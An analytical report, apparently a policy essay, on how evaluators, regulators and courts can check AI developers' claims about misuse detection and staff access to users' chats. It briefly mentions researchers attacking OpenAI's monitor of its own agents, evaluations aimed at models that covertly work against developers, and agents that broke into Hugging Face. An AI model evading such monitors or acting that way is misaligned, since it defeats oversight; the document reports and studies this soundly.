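None of these descriptions mentions who reads users' conversations or how much misuse the company catches. Faculty's testing of safeguards comes closest. It might show that a model refuses a dangerous request or that a filter blocks one, but it wouldn't show how many of the users who attempted fraud last month the company noticed.

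The most relevant work so far tested the monitoring of AI agents. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks in 2026 attacking the system that OpenAI uses to detect misbehaviour by its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. The same approach would work on a system that monitors customers. Testers would invent the misuse themselves, so nobody would have to read real users' chats.

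### Whether Accenture is independent

Accenture was already an important business partner of Anthropic's. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming the Accenture Anthropic Business Group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Accenture advises other companies on adopting AI, so it benefits when they trust Claude. If its evaluators found that Anthropic's staff had been reading business customers' prompts without good reason, they would have to report bad news about a product their colleagues recommend.

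Anthropic also pays for the evaluation. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly because it is urgent, but thinks the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations, published its letter on the same day as Anthropic's announcement. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The letter's conditions rule out evaluators that a frontier AI company owns or governs, that accept payment that depends on their findings, or that have "other significant commercial business" with such companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentioned the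 last condition alongside the Accenture partnership. A joint business group with 30,000 trained staff is significant business on any ordinary reading, so Accenture does not meet that condition.

Accenture might meet Anthropic's own standard for evaluators. In October, Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has so many other clients that it probably doesn't depend on Anthropic. But a firm can have a strong interest in a client's success without depending on that client, and Anthropic's wording doesn't obviously cover this.

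Anthropic expects to use several evaluators at once. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal is non-exclusive and that Accenture will evaluate other developers too. Having several evaluators would limit the damage from a biased one if they all examined the same question and published their disagreements. So far, Anthropic has mostly given them different questions.

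The nonprofits have critics too. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and others have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the forum's members share staff, board members and donors with one another and with the AI industry. One of his examples is the evaluator Guidelight, whose chief executive used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

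The forum has a longer standard on independence, called AEF-1. In a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) lists what he considers the standard's loopholes. He objects that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also argues that the standard can't stop a developer from influencing an evaluation by controlling access to the next one.

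Bak-Coleman scorns the fear of AI catastrophe that motivates many of these groups, and shared staff don't prove that anyone has softened a finding. His point about future access is stronger because it applies to every evaluator, whoever pays. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and signed the forum's letter, made a similar point to Reuters, saying evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost". Several of the letter's signatories also have an interest here, because they run organisations that could compete with Accenture for this work.

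### Control over what evaluators publish

Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had said they should have "editorial independence". Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over publication in private negotiations and were still seeking it on 5 October. One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

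The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Reuters also saw a contract under which an evaluator couldn't publish confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are normal in the technology industry, but a developer may regard the information a reader needs as confidential. For example, a company could plausibly argue that its miss rate should stay confidential because publishing it would help criminals.

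Anthropic replied that the report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and decisions about what to publish, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It routinely redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

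Anthropic's announcement on 15 October largely matched its reply. The company is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. Those in the upper two can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions. The arrangement gives the public the least assurance about newcomers, including Accenture, whose partnership Anthropic still described as early-stage.

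A developer's right to approve an audit report before publication matters most when the developer can choose among auditors. Suppose a developer with good monitoring would get a favourable report from 90% of auditors, and a developer with poor monitoring from 30%. A reader who thinks good and poor monitoring equally likely, and who sees one favourable report that the auditor would have published whatever it found, should raise the chance of good monitoring to 75%. If the developer instead hires three auditors and approves only the most favourable report, a developer with poor monitoring would have a favourable report to publish 66% of the time (1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup>), and the same report should raise the reader's estimate only to about 60%. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to prevent developers from selecting reports this way.

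An auditor also relies on employees who are willing to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak.

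Whoever is right about the dismissals, that fear would make a privacy claim much harder to check, because an unrecorded view of a user's chat may leave no evidence except an employee's memory. Apollo's terms with OpenAI also bar it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so, and readers would at least know there was something to ask about.

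### What the accord and the law require

These arrangements are voluntary, and companies can end them. President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September 2026. The accord is also voluntary, and CNBC quotes it as encouraging companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Reuters describes a one-page document that lists independent evaluation as one of four measures and does not explain how the reviews should work. A company could therefore keep its pledge by commissioning an audit of its models' knowledge of biology, without ever letting anyone examine its misuse detection or its staff's access to user data. OpenAI has said its November agreements fulfil its commitments under the accord.

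California's SB 53 is binding but leaves the same gap. It requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues explain that the definition is limited to death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, so even the break-in at Hugging Face didn't trigger a mandatory report. A developer probably wouldn't have to report that it had missed a large fraud, or that its staff had read chats out of curiosity. EU law makes some audits compulsory, as the next section explains.

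### An audit that would test both kinds of claim

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from a developer's safety claims and try to verify or falsify each one. Apollo designed this approach to evaluate models that might covertly work against their developers, but it also suits claims about monitoring.

The developer would first have to state its claims precisely enough that an auditor could show them to be false. Two examples are "between January and June, our staff opened only conversations that our systems had flagged or a user had reported" and "our systems flagged at least half of the conversations in which people used our models for fraud". An auditor could not test a general statement that safeguards are effective.

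To test the privacy claim, the auditor would pick entries at random from the access log and compare each stated reason with the conversation and its flag. This could expose false reasons but not missing entries, so the auditor would also gather evidence from elsewhere that staff had viewed conversations, such as support emails that quote a chat, engineers' fault reports, referrals to the police and the database's own record of queries, and look for each viewing in the log.

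If 3,000 such views all had entries, the upper limit on the share without entries would be about 0.1%, but only for the kinds of view that leave other traces. For views that leave no other traces, the auditor would need private interviews with staff, which METR asked developers in October to allow.

To test the detection claim, the auditor needs a sample of unflagged conversations. By the earlier figures, a company with 1,000 catches and 100 million unflagged conversations might need a sample of 1.2 million with no fraud in it to demonstrate 80% recall. That would take 20 people a year to read, but software could do most of the reading. Suppose the auditor's own software scans the sample and marks 5,000 conversations as suspicious. One person could read those in about four weeks and might confirm six as fraud.

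The auditor would mix planted cases into the sample to measure how much the software misses. If the software marks 90% of them, the six confirmed cases imply about 6.7 in the sample, or roughly 560 among all 100 million unflagged conversations. Recall would then be 1,000 ÷ 1,560, or 64%. Because the estimate rests on only six cases, allowing for chance alone, recall could be anywhere from about 45% to 83%. The auditor should therefore report the developer's claim to catch at least half of fraud as likely but unproven.

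The software would have to differ as much as possible from the developer's classifiers, because shared blind spots would inflate the recall estimate.

The developer shouldn't choose which conversations the auditor samples, or be able to remove any after learning which ones the auditor wants. It could commit itself in advance by giving the auditor a single hash of the list of all conversation IDs, just as a signed tree head commits a company to its access log. The auditor would then pick from the list at random. A developer could still leave conversations off the list before hashing it, so the auditor would also compare the list's length with other records, such as billing data. Sampling would have to happen before users' deletions took effect. It would also have to run throughout the period and without notice, so that the company couldn't lower its threshold for the week of the visit.

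The auditors would themselves intrude on users' privacy, so they should read conversations on the developer's premises, take no copies, and have their access logged like anyone else's. The developer would need to disclose in its privacy policy that an auditor might read consumers' chats. The sample would exclude customers with zero data retention, and the report should give their share of all use.

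The auditor would have the right to publish a set of figures agreed with the developer before the work began, whatever the results. For the privacy claim, the figures would cover how many views of user data were checked, how many had no valid reason and how many were missing from the log. For the detection claim, they would cover how many conversations were sampled, how many people read, how many cases were confirmed and a range for recall in each broad category of misuse.

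The developer could correct factual errors and redact details that would help an attacker, such as the wording that triggers a classifier. It couldn't redact the agreed figures, and the auditor would mark every redaction and explain its effect on the conclusions. Delaying publication by a few months would address most remaining security concerns.

The developer shouldn't choose its auditor or pay it directly. Several developers could pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue, and the fund would appoint auditors for fixed terms of several years, so that a company couldn't drop one after a bad report. The fund's board would need stricter rules than those Bak-Coleman criticises, including one requiring disclosure of its members' and donors' stakes in AI companies. Anthropic has endorsed pooled funding as a long-term aim. Until such a fund exists, an evaluator that uses its own money,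 as METR has proposed to do at Anthropic, has less reason to please the developer than one the developer pays, but it still needs the developer's permission to return.

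## What can regulators and courts compel companies to show?

Unlike embedded evaluators, who see what a developer agrees to show them, regulators and courts can demand documents, testimony and sometimes user conversations, and can punish a company that refuses or lies. Authorities in Europe and the United States used most of these powers on AI developers in 2025 and 2026, but the public has seen little of what they obtained.

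| Power | Who holds it | What they can obtain | Use on AI developers | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information requests and model evaluations under the AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office | Documents, answers and access to models | Requests to developers since August 2026 | No published replies |
| Investigations under data protection law | National authorities in the EU | Personal data, internal records and access to premises | Italy's case against OpenAI | A €15 million fine, which a court annulled |
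| Supervision under the Digital Services Act | The Commission, with national regulators | Yearly audits, risk assessments and internal data | X over its Grok tool; ChatGPT from January 2027 | No audit of a chatbot yet |
| Studies and subpoenas | The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Reports, documents and testimony | Seven chatbot companies in 2025; OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 | The topics of the questions, but no answers |
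| Orders in a lawsuit | Judges | Any relevant evidence, including chats | OpenAI, in a copyright case | 20 million chats for OpenAI's opponents, under a secrecy order |

### The AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce it against companies that provide general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Office can request technical documentation, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and issue fines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

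The office sent its first requests within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data. Developers of some of the most advanced models also had to describe their security, their use of independent evaluations, and how they monitor models already on the market. The monitoring question is directly relevant to claims about detecting misuse, because a developer now has to tell an authority how it watches for it.

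It is less clear how far the companies had to answer. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". For some AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, though the office can fine it for a misleading reply. But for providers of general-purpose models, the Act as adopted in 2024 allows fines for ignoring a request as well as for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

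The threat of a fine makes a false answer riskier than a false blog post, but the office still needs evidence to check the answer against. If a developer writes that it measures its miss rate every quarter, the office could ask for the last four results, the samples behind them and the names of the staff who reviewed the samples. Inventing all of that convincingly would take several people, and any of them might later reveal the fabrication.

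If a developer's answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model. But this power gives it access to models, not to users' chats, so an evaluation would reveal little about how much misuse the developer catches. The Commission also lacked some of the equipment for evaluations when enforcement began. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was building its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely on developers' statements.

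The Commission has not named the companies that received its requests. Arab48, a news site, reported on 11 October that officials were still reviewing the replies, and that a request does not mean a company has broken the law. The EU has at least received incident reports under the Act. According to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, OpenAI notified the EU of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. California's law did not require such a notice.

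The Act's duties for the most advanced models concern large-scale harm, such as biological attacks, cyberattacks and threats to fundamental rights. A developer might therefore have a good answer to every question the AI Office is entitled to ask, even if it missed a lot of ordinary fraud or its staff read more chats than it admitted.

### Italy's case against ChatGPT

Privacy claims fall more naturally under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. National authorities can require a company to hand over any personal data and information they need, and can inspect its premises and equipment. They could therefore compare an access log with the database behind it, which Anthropic's and Google's customers can't do.

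Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first to fine a company over a chatbot of this kind. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported in December 2024 that the Garante had fined OpenAI €15 million for training ChatGPT on people's personal data without an adequate legal basis and without telling them enough about it. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists further allegations that OpenAI had no system for verifying users' ages, had not run an information campaign the Garante had ordered, and had not notified the authority of a data breach on 20 March 2023.

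The breach, in which a bug let some users see the titles of other people's chats, came closest to testing a privacy promise. But OpenAI had publicly described the bug within days, so the dispute was about its duty to notify the Garante. The Garante did not accuse OpenAI of hiding how many conversations its staff read.

The Court of Rome suspended the order in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. It considered only one of OpenAI's ten objections, that the Garante had no jurisdiction. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary four days after the breach, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised it in February 2024, nine months before the Italian order. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations from before that date. The court disagreed,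 reasoning that it had to settle which authority was in charge before anyone could decide what kind of violation had occurred.

The ruling does not settle whether OpenAI broke the law, and the case passes to Ireland. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the Italian order as the only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind in Europe. Three years after the breach, no court had examined the evidence. Enforcement can be slow outside Europe too, as OpenAI's court challenge to a Canadian order over the Tumbler Ridge shooting shows.

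Users in the EU can also demand some information themselves. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a Finnish bank, that people can find out when and why a company's staff consulted their personal data, though normally not which employees did so. A ChatGPT or Claude user in the EU could therefore probably make a formal request for much of the information that Anthropic gives business customers in its access log. The company would answer from its own records, so the answer could omit a view that wasn't logged. But a user who received a false answer could complain to an authority that can inspect those records.

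### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires OpenAI to publish its European moderation figures, has stricter rules for the largest services. These rules cover ChatGPT because the European Commission designated it a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU* reports that it was the first AI chatbot to receive this designation, and that OpenAI had declared about 159.1 million monthly users of its search function. The threshold is 45 million. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the extra duties apply by January 2027.

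One of these duties is a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the DSA, including its requirement to publish indicators of how accurate automated moderation is. This should let an outsider, for the first time, compare OpenAI's published error rates with its internal records. But OpenAI will choose and pay the auditor, which raises the same doubts about independence as its voluntary arrangements. The first report will probably not be public until early 2028.

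The Commission can also demand internal data, inspect a company's premises and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission can examine the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems "where applicable", and that it will share supervision with Ireland's media regulator.

Researchers vetted by a regulator can also request internal data to study the risks a service creates and whether the company's countermeasures work, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). Such a researcher might ask OpenAI for a sample of unflagged searches to see what its filters missed. Other researchers have a right only to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, which excludes private chats.

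These powers may not cover most ChatGPT conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, although most people use it to chat, and the chat function doesn't always search the web. The Commission has designated a service narrowly before, covering Snapchat's social network but not its messages. But the DSA requires a company to assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could qualify. If it doesn't, an auditor could examine how ChatGPT handles a search for bomb-making instructions but might have no right to see how it handles the same question without a search.

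Other chatbots come under the strict rules only if they pass the threshold or belong to a designated service. Grok is part of X, a designated service, so the Commission could include it in the formal investigation of X that it opened in January 2026, after manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material appeared there. The Claude and Gemini chat apps are not designated.

### The Federal Trade Commission

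The FTC can act against almost any company that deceives consumers, as it did with Zoom, without proving intent. Anthropic's statement that every staff access goes into a log that reviewers cannot alter is specific enough for the agency to enforce.

In September 2025 the agency used its power to order companies to supply information for a study of chatbots that act as companions, particularly for children and teenagers. The orders went to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (FTC, 2025), but not to Anthropic or Microsoft. The agency also asked how the companies monitor for harm after release, how they enforce their own rules, and how they use or share personal information from users' conversations. These questions cover much of what outsiders want to know about both kinds of claim.

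Studies of this kind have no specific law enforcement purpose, and they can take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. The reports also tend to describe an industry's practices in general, so readers may not learn which companies' practices differed from what they told customers.

The FTC's 2026 inquiry could lead to a lawsuit. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, reported on 30 September that an FTC official had confirmed the inquiry. On 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, cites a person familiar with the inquiry, who said the FTC wanted marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. CBS News' *FTC issues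 subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas.

Because investigators requested marketing and privacy documents, the inquiry is relevant to more than rogue AI agents. With both sets of documents, they can compare what a company told customers with what its engineers recorded. They also plan to question senior executives about the companies' products, according to Curi's source. On the day the subpoenas went out, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

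The FTC normally keeps subpoenaed documents confidential, so the public will probably learn what they contain only if the agency sues or settles. If it closes the inquiry quietly, nobody outside the agency will know whether it found the companies' claims true or ran out of time.

The inquiry also covers METR, the nonprofit that evaluates models at Anthropic, and Curi's source expected other outside organisations to receive demands later. An evaluator's notes could give investigators a valuable second source, but a developer that expects the government to obtain them may become less candid with its evaluators.

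### Deleted chats in the New York Times case

A lawsuit can make a company reveal more than a regulator's letter can, because the opposing side has a strong motive to find fault with the company's answers. In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, and other newspapers and authors brought similar claims. The newspapers wanted ChatGPT's logs to see whether it reproduced their articles or drew away their readers. The case has become the best test so far of what a court can make an AI developer reveal, although it concerns copyright rather than privacy or misuse.

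In January 2025 the newspapers told the court that OpenAI was deleting logs they might need. According to Law360's *OpenAI: ChatGPT Output Preservation ‘Unprecedented’ Privacy Violation*, the court at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything and instead asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats of users who wanted them deleted. But on 13 May, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" until further notice (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

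OpenAI (2025) objected the next day that the order overrode its commitments to hundreds of millions of people. Wang declined to reconsider, though she told the company at a hearing that the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever" (Bloomberg Law, *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case*, 2025). In June, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order. He thought it permissible to infer that some users delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data*, 2025).

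The programmer Simon Willison noted that the order covered API replies to paying customers as well as consumers' chats. OpenAI normally deleted those replies after 30 days. OpenAI said the order did not affect API customers with zero data retention. By October, the court had ended OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats, effective 26 September 2025, as Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025) describes. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved.

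OpenAI kept deleted chats for more than four months under the preservation order, as its terms allowed. The case shows that a legal order can suspend a company's promise to delete data, even when the dispute has nothing to do with the user. Zero data retention gave users stronger protection because it left no stored text to preserve.

The dispute also gave the public unusually good evidence that OpenAI had been deleting chats as promised. The newspapers, which had every reason to want the logs intact, complained to a judge that the logs were disappearing. Their complaint doesn't prove that OpenAI deleted every copy, but it is stronger evidence of deletion than the company's own help page because it came from an opponent.

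### Twenty million conversations

The newspapers then sought the logs themselves. They asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's offer of a sample of 20 million. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample itself and hand over only conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). In November, Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample. OpenAI replied that it knew of no court that had ordered "wholesale production of personal information at this scale", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). Stein affirmed Wang's order on 5 January 2026.

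Wang's reason for including apparently irrelevant chats also applies outside copyright. OpenAI relies on fair use, a US legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission, and one test is whether the copy competes with the original. Conversations that never quote a newspaper can still show whether people use ChatGPT instead of reading one. Similarly, someone investigating missed misuse needs unselected conversations, because a company's search finds only the kinds of misuse the company knows how to look for.

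The judges acknowledged that users had sincere privacy interests but thought three safeguards protected them. The sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI removed identifying details, and a protective order restricted what the lawyers could do with the material. Stein also distinguished ChatGPT users from people whose phones the police had tapped, because the users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. That reasoning would apply to anything typed into a chatbot, so it offers users little reassurance.

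OpenAI said the sample came from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024, so most people in it were probably not those whose deleted chats OpenAI had to keep in 2025. A small sampling rate can still affect many users. If OpenAI drew the 20 million logs at random from 40 billion, each log had a 0.05% chance of inclusion, and a user with 500 chats had about a 22% chance (1 − 0.9995<sup>500</sup>) of having at least one in the sample. None of these people had a say, and none could find out whether the newspapers' experts had read their chats.

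Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter that stops ChatGPT from repeating protected text. That brought the total to 108 million, close to the newspapers' original request.

In July the newspapers asked the court to sanction OpenAI for deceiving it, alleging that the company had destroyed millions of chat histories and had claimed for two years that it couldn't search its data for their articles when it could. Crane-Newman, who writes for the Daily News, one of the plaintiffs, reports in *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI* that they base this on the testimony of an OpenAI expert, whose exact words are redacted. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", and *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright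 MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that in August it denied having violated the preservation order or misrepresented its search abilities. If the newspapers are right, OpenAI's statements to a federal judge were unreliable, and this came to light only when somebody questioned an employee under oath.

### Employees who report false claims

Subpoenas work best when investigators know what to ask for, and sometimes an insider can tell them. In 2022 Peiter Zatko, whom Twitter had hired as head of security in 2020 and dismissed in January 2022, sent disclosures about the company to the FTC, the Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. He alleged that about half of the staff had access to live systems containing user data, that Twitter did not reliably delete the data of people who closed their accounts, and that it had misled regulators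 about its security. Twitter called his account a false narrative full of inaccuracies.

These claims were about staff access and deletion, and AI developers' customers now have to take similar claims largely on trust. Zatko supplied internal documents and testified to the Senate under oath. His word alone didn't prove the allegations, and he had a grievance against Twitter, which had dismissed him. But he told investigators which records to demand, and a false account would have put him at legal risk. His disclosure mattered more to the FTC because Twitter was under a 2011 order not to mislead users about security.

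US law protects people like Zatko partly because it protects investors. Employers may not use confidentiality agreements to stop someone from reporting suspected securities fraud to the SEC, or retaliate against someone who does. The SEC also pays informants a share of large penalties. An employee who knew that an AI developer's staff were reading unflagged chats, despite a promise not to, would have to argue that the promise misled investors or rely on other laws, whose coverage is uneven. California's SB 53, for example, protects certain staff who report catastrophic risks, but a privacy violation would seldom qualify.

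European law fits the problem better. An EU directive protects people who report breaches of data protection law, and the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has launched a tool for whistleblowers.

In most of these schemes, employees have the strongest protection when they report to an authority. A reviewer who informally told an embedded evaluator about an unlogged view of user data might have much less. OpenAI employees probably noticed this difference after the company dismissed three of their colleagues in October, two of whom linked their dismissal to their contact with evaluators. An evaluator's contract could give staff the right to speak to the evaluator in confidence, with the same protection from retaliation they would have with a regulator.

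### Is official access another form of surveillance?

A ChatGPT user tried to join the newspapers' case in 2025, arguing that the preservation order created a nationwide "mass surveillance program". Wang rejected the argument that ordering a private company to keep certain data for a lawsuit could create such a program. She was right about that order, because it gave the government no data.

The objection is stronger when a regulator has a standing power to sample chats. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and legal troubles, and many would object more to an official reading these than to a company employee doing so. The police could request the regulator's copies, or someone could steal them. A government hostile to its critics might find reasons to audit conversations about protests. If users censor themselves as a result, the audits will have caused some of the harm that privacy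 promises are meant to prevent.

Supporters of official access have offered several ways to reduce this risk, each with a cost to the quality of the evidence.

**De-identified samples.** OpenAI's removal of personal details helped persuade Wang to release the logs. Law360 quotes her citing the company's "exhaustive de-identification of all 20 million" chats. But de-identification software misses some details. If one conversation in ten contains a name, address or similar detail, and the software cleans 99% of these conversations, 20,000 of the 20 million would still identify somebody.

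Removing obvious identifying details may not be enough to protect users' identities. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with a number in place of each name. Reporters at The New York Times soon traced one number to a 62-year-old woman in Georgia through searches about her town and her surname. The newspapers' sample should be safer because a court restricts its use, whereas AOL published its data to the world. But conversations are longer than searches and may be easier to recognise.

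De-identification also makes misuse harder to judge. If the software has removed a name, a reviewer may be unable to tell whether a violent message is about a real classmate or a character in a story. The software also breaks the link between one user's conversations, so an attack spread across several of them would look like a set of harmless questions. And if the developer runs the software, the investigator has to trust that it removed only identifying details.

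**Queries on the company's premises.** An investigator can search chats on the company's computers and take away only totals. OpenAI proposed to the newspapers that it would search its own logs and hand over the matches, which would have left it in control of the result. An investigator learns much more by writing the query and looking at some of the conversations it did not match.

Even then, the company controls the computer. In November 2024 the newspapers' lawyers told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data on a computer OpenAI provided, and that OpenAI engineers had erased search results from it. The lawyers said they had no reason to think this was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a change that the newspapers had requested and said it had no reason to think any files were lost. An investigator could guard against such accidents by saving each day's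 results on separate storage. If the results are only counts, that storage need not contain any conversations.

**Logs and metadata only.** An investigator intrudes least by seeing only access logs, flags and deletion records, and no conversation text. These records can show whether staff opened conversations that had no flag, how long flagged chats stayed in storage, and whether a ban followed a review. A "self-harm" label beside an account number is sensitive in itself, but the investigator can ask for random codes in place of account numbers. This approach can test many privacy claims, but it can't show whether a flag was justified or reveal misuse that was never flagged.

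How far an investigation intrudes on users' privacy should depend on the claim being checked. Logs are usually enough to check who opened conversations. Checking precision, the share of flagged chats that are actual misuse, takes a sample of flagged chats, many of which a company reviewer has already read. Only checking recall, the share of all misuse that gets flagged, requires reading unflagged conversations. Asking for millions of full transcripts to check a claim about staff access is excessive.

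### Staff and expertise

Compulsory access produces a great deal of material. Reading 20 million conversations at two minutes each would take more than 300 people a full year, so a regulator has to use software and work out what the software misses. It also has to employ people who know how a classifier threshold works and where a developer might store a second copy of its logs, and they can usually earn more at the companies.

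The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser and can draw on a panel of 60 experts. That is a reasonable start, but the office is also reviewing replies on copyright from dozens of companies. Much of the work on ChatGPT falls to Ireland, where the data protection authority took over the Italian case and the media regulator helps supervise compliance with the DSA. The FTC must watch businesses across the American economy as well as two AI laboratories.

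Even a well-funded investigator can struggle to find out which records exist. The newspapers say their lawyers and technical experts needed two years and sworn testimony to learn that OpenAI could search its own logs. A regulator that had requested those search results by letter might have been told they were unavailable and accepted that answer.
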